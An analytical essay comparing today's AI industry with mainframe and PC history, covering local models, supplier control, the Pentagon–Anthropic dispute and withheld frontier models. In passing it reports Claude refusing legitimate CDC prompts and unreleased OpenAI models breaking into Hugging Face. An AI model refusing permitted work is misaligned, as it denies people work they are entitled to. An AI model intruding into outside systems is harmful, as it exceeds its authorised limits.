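The history of the Altair and the Apple II supports the idea that personal computers only had to be good enough to succeed. Power efficiency explains less of their success, at least for desktop machines. Time-sharing customers bought PCs because they were cheap and responded immediately, and hardly any of them cared how much power the machines used. Efficiency helped indirectly, because chips that used little power were also small and cheap to cool. It matters more directly in a laptop or a phone, where the battery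 and heat limit what the chip can do.

AI differs most from the 1980s in how long a user takes to recover the price of a machine. A customer who spent $300 a month on time-sharing could recover the price of a PC quickly. Epoch AI put the price of Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, at just under $2,500 in 2025. At the OpenRouter price that the Stanford group used, that sum would have bought about 4 billion tokens of output from a hosted gpt-oss-120b, a model too big for the card. A person who asked for 100 replies of 1,000 tokens every day would need more than a century to use them up. A coding agent that reads 20 million tokens a day would cost $2,500 in a little over two years, so heavy users again have the most to gain from owning the machine.

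Hosted prices also fall as the owner's card ages. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. A user who expects to recover the cost of a machine in two years may find after one that the hosted alternative costs a fifth as much as it did. PC buyers did not face a rival whose price was falling that fast. Privacy or control may still be good reasons to run AI on one's own machine, but saving money on ordinary chat is not.

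### How far open models lag

Local AI depends on open-weight models, so it can be no better than the best of those. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day since January, its researchers took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not clearly better on an index that combines many benchmarks. They resampled the scores to allow for uncertainty, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When they instead required its central estimate to be higher, the lag was six months.

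The difference averaged 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so open models are keeping pace but not gaining. Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low, because open models do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed laboratories do not release all their best models.

Other estimates from 2026 vary with the skill:

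- **General ability.** yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It scored 51, though, while the best closed model had already reached 60.
- **Cyber skills.** Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, researchers at Epoch AI put it at six to seven months (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*).
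- **Visual and spatial reasoning.** In a test on assembling IKEA furniture, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months.

A lag of four to seven months is short by the standards of the 1960s, when DEC took about 20 years to produce a machine powerful enough for ordinary business work. But these figures are for the best open models of any size, and most users could not run them at home. *Kimi K2.6, Qwen, and Gemma 4* (2026) describes one of the leaders, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as having a trillion parameters, with about 32 billion active per token. Even when heavily compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, and an RTX 5090 has only 32 gigabytes of memory. The model would fit on a server with eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes in total, but Yuan and Long price such a server at $350,000. A company can own one, but an individual would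 have to use Kimi K2.6 through a hosted service, as with Claude.

Compression also reduces accuracy. In the Stanford tests, cutting the precision of the weights from 16 bits to 4 reduced energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5 and lowered accuracy by about five points. A large model at low precision still usually beat a smaller one at full precision, so memory limits a local machine more than processing speed does.

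Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models running on a single top gaming graphics card matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

Newer evidence shows fast progress but gives no comparable figure in months. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open model that would run on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. Its score on Artificial Analysis's index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, though the ratio of those scores doesn't measure how much more intelligent the models became. The laptop stayed the same, so the whole gain came from better models. PC owners in the 1980s mostly had to buy a new machine to get that kind of gain.

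Even an enthusiast's forecast implies a long wait before people can run models as capable as today's best on their own machines. At a 2026 conference, Ahmad Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, a forecast he called conservative (AI Engineer, 2026). Closed models had reached that level by March 2026, so the card's owner would get it more than a year and a half later.

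### Long tasks

The case for local AI is strong for tasks such as rewriting an email, where it matters little that local models lag behind the best ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that 77% of ChatGPT requests are for practical guidance, information or writing, which rarely need the best model.

The case for running models locally is weaker for agents, which carry out a task in many steps. Suppose that a hosted model gets 99.9% of steps right and a local model 99%. A user asking single questions would hardly notice the difference. On a 100-step task, the hosted model would finish without an error 90% of the time and the local one 37%. Agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the real gap should be smaller, but the advantage of a better model still grows with the length of the task.

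The main Stanford study did not cover agents. It left out prompts of more than 32,000 characters, or about 8,000 tokens, while agents may work with hundreds of thousands of tokens. According to its online summary, the gap between local and frontier models is up to 45 percentage points on agent tasks, long-term planning and long documents. In an appendix, the group tested 245 tasks with several steps. MiniMax-M2.5, a Chinese open model, completed 37.5% of a set of command-line tasks on the Mac and 39.7% on a server with eight H100s. On a set of research and general-assistant tasks, it completed 14.2% on the Mac and 16.4% on the server. The group says that its main findings therefore carry over to agents.

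The results carry over only in part. The appendix compares the same open models on two kinds of hardware, so it tests whether a compressed model still works on a Mac. It includes no closed models, so it does not show how much worse off a Mac owner is than someone using the best hosted agent. The Mac also took about 11 times as long as the other hardware and used roughly three times as much energy.

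A small test from April 2026 is more encouraging. *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now* (2026) reports that two new models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, completed 90% of a set of coding-agent runs on a laptop. Comparable models from four months earlier had completed none. Leading hosted models scored between 80% and 100%, so the tasks were probably too easy to separate the best models from merely capable ones, but a capable model is enough for a programmer with similar tasks.

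Demand may be moving away from the work that suits small machines. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate by two Epoch AI researchers that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. A shortage should help local AI, because hosted services will raise prices or ration use. But agents use far more tokens than chat does. If one request in 100 is an agent task that uses 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat reply, agents use 91% of all tokens. Moving every chat onto users' own machines would then remove only 9% of the tokens that data centres process.

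Data centres are also quickly getting better at this work. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while the world's raw AI computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Most likely, personal machines will answer a large share of the questions and data centres will do most of the computing.

### The four conditions in AI

Anyone can now get the parts of a local AI system. Apple, Nvidia and AMD sell the chips, and the weights of open models are free to download. But developers earn nothing directly from weights they give away and may stop releasing them, whereas Intel earned money on every processor it sold to Ed Roberts for the Altair. Epoch AI's database lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, both from spring 2026, as available only over a network, although both companies were known for open models. Meta has since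 released another open model. Laptops and data centres also compete for memory, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues warn that higher memory prices could slow the spread of local models.

Hosted AI does not seem to serve any large group as badly as IBM served engineers and hobbyists. People who work offline, handle confidential files or want to alter a model have good reasons to run their own, but most others can open a capable chatbot on any phone. Some of the apparent demand for local AI is for agents that run on users' computers but rely on models running elsewhere. OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own computers, had more than 131,000 stars, a kind of bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub by March 2026. One of its imitators, PicoClaw, needs less than 10 megabytes of memory, while even a compressed model with a billion parameters takes up about 500 megabytes. The model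 behind such an agent must therefore run elsewhere, which makes the device a thin client that also stores the user's files.

A small machine can now run an AI model well enough for everyday chat and some programming. But buyers of the Altair were comparing it with having no computer at all, while the owner of a local model can switch to a better hosted one in seconds. To compete, a local model therefore has to come close to the best hosted model or offer something the hosted model lacks, such as privacy.

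The condition that fits worst is that newcomers have time to improve before the leaders respond. IBM ignored hobbyists for years, but OpenAI made gpt-oss-120b, the best local model in the Stanford study, and Google makes the Gemma models. If local AI grows, these companies may lose some hosted business, but they already supply models that can replace it. The Chinese developers look more like DEC, since they grew by serving people who could not or would not use the leading American models. But they also sell hosted services, and Alibaba is one of the world's larger cloud providers.

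IBM's mainframe profits collapsed only when networks let companies divide a job between desktop machines and shared servers. Software that sends each request to either a local or a hosted model could play the same role in AI, because the two would compete for every request. A company that controlled that software would be in a strong position, whoever owned the machines.

### Concentration in llama.cpp

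Local AI already has a central piece of shared software, llama.cpp. Georgi Gerganov, a programmer, started it in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA model on ordinary computers instead of expensive Nvidia cards. It compresses a model's weights so that they fit in normal memory, and popular programs such as Ollama and LM Studio rely on it. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) examined the 7,681 changes that the project accepted between its start and March 2026, sorting them by the files they touched and tracing contributors' employers through email addresses and public profiles.

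Individual contributors wrote about 65% of the changes in the first quarters and about 30% by 2026. Companies and the project's core team wrote most of the rest. The number of supported model families grew from one to 104, and the core team and volunteers did most of that work. The companies that made the models contributed 6.7% of the changes that involved models, and the typical family had none from its maker.

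Chip makers were more active, because a chip that runs llama.cpp badly is hard to sell for local use. Llama.cpp now supports 17 kinds of hardware. AMD, Intel, Huawei and Apple have little or no share of the market for data-centre chips, but all are well represented in llama.cpp. This suggests that local AI gives them a market where Nvidia is less dominant. Of the downloads labelled for particular hardware, about 24% were for Nvidia's CUDA, 9% for Apple's equivalent and 6% for Huawei's.

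Nvidia still has a large influence. Lee and colleagues counted about 800 changes to the CUDA code, nearly twice as many as for Apple's chips, but Nvidia's own engineers wrote only a minority of them. Other people keep Nvidia's cards working well because so many users have one. Nvidia put more effort into the code for Vulkan, an open standard meant to work on any company's graphics chip, where its share of the changes rose from almost nothing to about half by 2026. One of Nvidia's changes added a feature that only its own chips support, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for all chips could follow. AMD and the Chinese firm Moore Threads instead wrote thin layers of code that let their chips use the CUDA version.

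Hugging Face, which runs the main website where developers publish open models, hired Gerganov and the core llama.cpp team in February 2026, so one company now distributes open models and maintains llama.cpp. Hugging Face had already helped to build the script that converts published models into llama.cpp's file format, and the feature that loads them directly from the Hugging Face site. Its investors include Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel and AMD, although it reportedly turned down a further $500 million from Nvidia to avoid having one dominant shareholder.

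Lee and colleagues conclude that running models on personal machines moves control to whoever makes the models run on those machines. The record better supports a weaker version of that claim. Counting code changes shows who did the work, but not who could stop others from doing it. Hugging Face charges nothing for llama.cpp and has kept its permissive licence, so anybody may copy the code and continue developing it without the company, which PC makers could not do with Windows. But they would have to pay programmers to keep up with 17 kinds of hardware and several new model designs a month, and Gerganov's original company had not found a lasting way to pay for that on its own.

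## Who controls the machine

Someone who has downloaded llama.cpp and an open model can keep using both, whatever Hugging Face or the model's developer decides. Someone who uses a hosted model needs its developer's continued permission, and the developer may in turn need permission from whoever owns the chips. Market shares show how few suppliers there are, but a customer also needs to know what a supplier can do in a dispute.

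### A mainframe on the customer's premises

IBM's power over its customers was mainly commercial. It set the rent, chose when to replace a model and when to stop supporting it, and, as Ward and Barker note, restricted how customers could use its software. Its own engineers maintained the leased machines. The basic rent on a System/360 covered 176 hours of use a month, about one shift each working day, and a meter counted the hours so that IBM could charge for extra ones.

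The meter on a rented IBM computer recorded only how long the machine had run. The customer's own operators chose the jobs, and the tapes and disks stayed in the customer's building. In a dispute, IBM could raise the rent or ask for its machine back, but it could not shut the machine off remotely to stop that night's payroll. Customers could also leave fairly easily. In 1971, IBM offered discounts to customers who kept disk and tape equipment for at least a year, which implies that the ordinary commitment was shorter.

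Employees had much less control of the machine than their employers did. The company's computer department had roughly the same power over a programmer waiting for a job to run as a cloud provider now has over a company.

### Renting time on a supplier's machine

A time-sharing firm's computer held its customers' files and ran their programs, so the firm could measure and ration each customer's use and disconnect anyone. Cloud providers have the same powers. The provider of a hosted model can also alter the model, retire it, or make it refuse certain requests.

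| Supplier's power | Leased mainframe | Time-sharing or cloud | Hosted model | Open-weight model on a rented machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See how much the customer uses | Hours only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| See the content of the work | No | Often possible, but contracts restrict it | Usually, because its computers process every request | Often possible, but contracts restrict it |
| Limit use | Only by charging for extra hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
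| End the service | By collecting the machine | Almost at once | Almost at once | Yes, but the customer can take the model elsewhere |
| Change the product | By offering a new one | Partly | Yes | No |
| Refuse a particular request | No | Rarely | Yes | Only through the model's training, which the customer can alter |

Limits on use are already common. When Anthropic was short of chips, it counted subscribers' requests more heavily against their usage limits between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, which pushed some work to quieter hours (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*).

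Mainframes had no equivalent to an AI model's refusals, since a System/360 ran any valid program its operators loaded. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), part of a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US government, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explains how these refusals arise. The commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's model, has three layers of protection: training shapes how the model responds, other software checks incoming requests and can sometimes block them, and a usage policy forbids certain applications.

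The training and the checking software can block requests from a customer who has broken no rule. In 2025 the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The government's lawyers cited these refusals against Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it had worked promptly with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency blamed the company or disliked the solution.

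### Who depends on whom

Mainframe customers depended on IBM for nearly everything, but they did not need its permission to run a job. A chatbot now depends on a chain of companies, each of which can withhold something it needs.

| Layer | Who holds it | What they can withhold | Who depends on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | ASML | Machines, parts and servicing | TSMC |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC | Factory capacity | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD |
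| Chip design | Nvidia, and Google for its TPUs | Chips and software updates | Data-centre owners |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave, SpaceX | Running capacity | OpenAI, Anthropic and many other businesses |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others | Access to a model | Businesses, public bodies, individuals |
| Government | Chiefly the United States | Export licences, contracts, legal permission | All of the above |

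The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), so a second supplier is unlikely to appear soon.

Some of the companies that rent computers to OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with them. The oddest case is SpaceX, xAI's owner, which had planned to train its Grok models on three data-centre sites working as one. According to ifeng's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), which retells a Bloomberg report, the plan failed partly because the network between Colossus 1 and the other sites, more than ten miles away, was too slow. Colossus 1 also mixed several generations of chips, and in a linked cluster the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones.

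SpaceX instead rented the site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). At the full rate, that is $3.75 billion a quarter, more than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Even Google, the largest owner of AI chips, has become a SpaceX tenant, agreeing to pay $920 million a month (Moon 2026, *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month*). The start-up Reflection AI will pay another $150 million a month through 2029. Nvidia is on both sides of that deal, since it sells chips to SpaceX and has invested in Reflection (Constantin 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*).

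Musk has described the Anthropic deal as short-term. He says that SpaceX can end it early with enough notice, and might need the capacity back if computing becomes very scarce. Because SpaceX builds its own models, it has a reason to do this at the worst moment for Anthropic. But SpaceX would also lose a great deal, since by November more than half its revenue came from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Each company can now hurt the other, which probably makes a sudden end to the deal less likely than Musk's remarks suggest.

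### Cut-offs, bans and withdrawals

In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft does not allow mass surveillance of civilians, and that its review had used its own business records, not the customer's content. The Israeli military had said it worked with such companies under legally supervised agreements, and an Israeli official said losing the services would not harm its operations. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article.

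Microsoft could therefore cut off a government customer, but it acted only after journalists told it what the customer was doing, and the customer had time to leave.

A smaller customer may find it much harder to cope with losing service. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services within days and said it was talking with the EU about keeping them running.

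Model developers can also bar particular companies. xAI used Claude's answers to train its own programming model for months, a practice called distillation, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026). Anthropic cut off xAI's access, but xAI's engineers reportedly carried on through personal accounts and an intermediary until at least mid-May 2026, by which time Anthropic had agreed to rent Colossus 1. Musk had earlier admitted that xAI partly used OpenAI's models to train Grok and called the practice common in the industry, but did not say how much it had relied on Anthropic's. If the report is accurate, a ban on a company is hard to enforce, because the provider can recognise an account but not always the person behind it.

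OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o affected far more people. On 7 August 2025 the company released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around the old model and others because they missed its warmer manner. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that the company had underestimated how much some people valued it. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That is a reasonable commercial argument, although 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is still a lot of people.

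IBM also retired products, but machines already in customers' computer rooms kept working. System/370 could also run programs written for System/360, while a new language model may respond differently to every instruction a customer has written. The GPT-4o protest succeeded for six months because many users complained at once, and a single business with an unusual use would have had little influence.

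### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-documented dispute over permitted use was between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security work, on other companies' platforms. The contract terms forbade its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

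Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, replied on 24 February 2026 that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the military. He set a deadline of 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for companies that might expose the military to spying or sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

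Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The Pentagon still required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and the company pointed out this contradiction in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Hegseth had threatened both to ban Claude and to force Anthropic to supply it, which suggests that the Pentagon had come to depend on it.

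Two courts then reached opposite conclusions about two designations made under different laws. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The government had first argued that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, but later conceded that Anthropic could not and that Claude was no riskier than other AI models.

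On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found that the Pentagon had acted reasonably and had not retaliated. Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a vital supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

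On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Nobody disputes that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, but there is disagreement over whether it may also punish the one it rejects. Lin's account is stronger on the facts about control. Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract, and the company could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude. In that respect, Claude Gov was more like a leased mainframe than a public chatbot.

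Katsas's worry still has some basis, because a model keeps its training wherever it runs and might refuse a military request even if its developer has no access to it. But the refusals at the public health agency came from the commercial version, and Anthropic says that its government customers had otherwise praised Claude's performance.

### What protects customers

A contract can rule out most of these powers in advance, but the protection varies. Google's deal with SpaceX runs until June 2029, while Anthropic initially committed to only six months, which gave it flexibility but less certainty about keeping its chips. Courts also take much longer to rule than a cut-off takes to happen. Lin's main ruling came six months after Trump's order.

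Using several providers helps if one of them fails or turns hostile. Anthropic rents computing from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, so none of them could shut it down alone. But a shortage of Nvidia chips or an order from the US government would affect all three. A school or small business may also lack the money and preparation to use several providers.

For most customers, an accidental outage is probably a greater risk than a deliberate cut-off. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major failures mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. Microsoft's outage in November affected police departments, schools, governments and AI developers. In a survey Haranas cites, 57% of operators said their latest major outage had cost more than $100,000. A mainframe breakdown stopped only one organisation's work at a time.

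Governments can pay for their own computing capacity. About 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 came from "sovereign AI", its term for projects that governments outside the US support in their national interest. But Epoch AI finds that companies, not states, seem to own most of this capacity. A national project may therefore leave universities and public bodies still renting computing capacity, but from a domestic company instead of a foreign one.

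Open-weight models on rented machines give an ordinary business more protection. Nobody can retire or alter its copy, and it can retrain the model if the refusals get in the way. The big clouds all host such models, and the business could move to any of dozens of smaller AI clouds. It gives up some quality, because the best open models trail the closed ones by months, and it must still follow the cloud provider's rules. Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance, for example, would apply to an open model running on its servers.

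### Concentration as a point of regulation

Sastry and colleagues see an advantage in having so few suppliers. They argue that computing power is the easiest part of AI for governments to regulate, partly because only a few companies make the chips. Chips are also physical objects, so officials can count them and keep them from particular buyers, and a large cluster uses enough electricity to be hard to hide. Data, algorithms and finished models are harder to control because they are easy to copy.

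An AI regulator would also have few places to inspect. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, large enough for a major training run at the time. A regulator in 1967 could have asked IBM where most of America's 35,000 computers were, but would have had to visit thousands of organisations to learn what the machines were used for.

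A system of this kind might work in four steps:

1. A register records who buys large numbers of AI chips.
2. Cloud providers check their customers' identities and report very large training jobs.
3. A regulator checks whether the developer has met safety requirements.
4. If it has not, the provider stops supplying the machines.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on large clusters and training runs. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

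Sastry and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the method. A finished model needs far less computing power to run than to train, so the method works better for controlling development than for controlling use. Better algorithms can produce the same abilities with fewer chips, and some specialised models may be dangerous without needing many. Several of them worked at OpenAI, which such rules would cover, though the paper does not endorse any particular policy.

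Later critics have focused on the amount of computing that should trigger oversight. In a 2024 paper on the limits of compute thresholds, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between computing power and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. Ord argued in 2025 that training thresholds would fail if developers got better results by using more computing for each answer. These are strong objections to a fixed threshold but weaker objections to tracking who has the chips, because using heavy computing to answer questions also requires data centres.

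Concentration would also make abuse easier. Hegseth could end contracts and frighten off contractors, but Anthropic kept its chips and its other customers. A government with the power to order a few cloud providers to stop renting to a developer could close it within days. OpenAI and Anthropic would be especially exposed because they own so little hardware. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power as a risk of their own proposal. They recommend legal safeguards and would exempt small-scale computing, so a person running a model on a laptop would have nothing to report.

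## When the provider keeps its best model

OpenAI and Anthropic own few of the machines they run on, but they own their models, which are a different kind of asset from anything IBM had. IBM sold processing, so a System/360 did nothing useful until the customer's programmers had written a program, such as one for payroll, and its clerks had supplied the data. A frontier model can write that program and can often do the work of the person who would have used it.

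An AI developer can gain more by keeping its best model than IBM could by keeping its best mainframe. IBM earned no rent on a large mainframe it kept and had only so much work of its own to run on it, so it offered its best machines to anyone who could pay. An AI developer can use its best model for almost any intellectual task, in as many copies as its chips allow. One per cent of the chips that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would fill about 2,200 eight-chip servers. If each served 16 users at once, as in Yuan and Long's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI could run about 35,000 copies on that one per cent. A stronger model would probably be larger and run in fewer copies, but still in thousands.

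### Models that stay inside the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, is based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that by late 2026 both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

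Public results support the anonymous sources' main claim, though sources in a dispute may exaggerate. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

Not every withheld model gives its provider a large secret advantage. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic disclosed in an August risk report. Staff used it heavily for coding, agents and generating data, and found it noticeably better at many internal tasks. But the company said it was one of many exploratory versions it trains with no intention of selling, and a smaller advance than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, Anthropic's stronger line of models, earlier in the year.

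A developer can also sell a model but hold back some of its abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity skill. It planned to release Astra widely but limit the strongest of those skills to trusted testers at first.

The stated reason in these cases is safety, not a wish to keep rivals weak. Whatever the motive, customers cannot buy the best model. Withholding a model also does not remove the danger. Unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

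Some insiders would like companies to keep their strongest models in-house for good and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. The developer would then sell results instead of access to the model, and would decide which industries to enter. Korinek and Vipra noticed a mild version of the problem in 2023, when OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, putting them ahead of their competitors. They suggest adopting the rule that requires electricity companies to treat similar customers alike. That rule would help with selective access, but not with a model that a company offers to nobody.

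### How a model could help to build the next one

A withheld model is most valuable to its owner if it speeds up AI research. Korinek and Vipra's intelligence feedback loop has four steps:

1. A developer uses part of its compute to run many copies of its best model.
2. The copies do some of the work of AI research, such as writing code, designing experiments and interpreting the results.
3. The research finds better training methods, so the same amount of compute produces a better model.
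4. The better model replaces the old one in the first step and does more of the research, or does it better.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first improved model takes 12 months and each model lets the developer work twice as fast on the next. The following rounds take six months, three months and so on, and any number of them would fit into two years. But if each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the last, every round takes 12 months and progress stays steady. If the difficulty grows faster than that, progress slows even though the models keep getting better at research.

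IBM had a weak version of this loop. It used its own computers to help design new ones, for example to check circuits and plan wiring. To see why this mattered so little, let s be the share of the work that a tool speeds up and m the factor by which it does so. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/m)

If computers had done a tenth of IBM's design work instantly, IBM would have finished only 10% sooner. A competitor could also lease the same IBM computer and get the same help, but an AI developer's rivals can't rent an AI model that the developer keeps to itself.

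According to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to its systems as of May 2026. If writing code takes half of a research project and AI does 80% of that part instantly, the project goes 1.7 times as fast. For the project to go much faster, AI must also take over choosing the experiments and running them efficiently.

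### Measuring AI's help with research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. It used eight research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning a model, which were kept secret so that no model could have seen the answers. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, always Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100 for 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts did the same tasks under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt on each task became the standard.

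The score is a compute multiplier. A model that reaches the expert's result in 20 hours instead of 40 scores 2, because its choices get twice as much out of the chip. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

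Models' final scores after the full 40 hours doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration. Recent models reach an expert's result much sooner than earlier ones did, but the best result models can reach has kept improving at the same pace. The third step of the loop needs better results as well as quicker ones, so this is a reason to doubt that the loop is already running fast.

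Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having a model classify 540 submissions. None contained a component missing from the published literature, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts' submissions had no such component either, so the result reflects the limits of 40 hours on one chip as much as the limits of AI.

Real research is also messier. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested kept 49% and 40% of their multipliers, but four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop.

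In the pilot study behind *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, randomly gave participants either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This comes close to measuring what researchers gain from having a better model than their rivals. But the study covered one narrow task, and METR published the result as an unpolished note.

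The most dramatic figures come from OpenAI. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model that has had no further training predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, fitted a line to 13 models dating back to GPT-3.5, all tested on OpenAI's code. The loss, a logarithmic measure, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

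The feedback loop would produce this, but so would other causes. gw (2026) notes in a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research arriving at once. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining and then used chips it had been unable to use well, ordinary human work would explain most of the jump.

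In comments on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist raises a similar doubt about general ability, as measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each company sped up only once. Nostalgebraist therefore suspects that both speed-ups came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Coding agents were not yet good enough to have caused OpenAI's speed-up. Epoch AI also found faster progress on three of four measures and traced it to models that reason at length.

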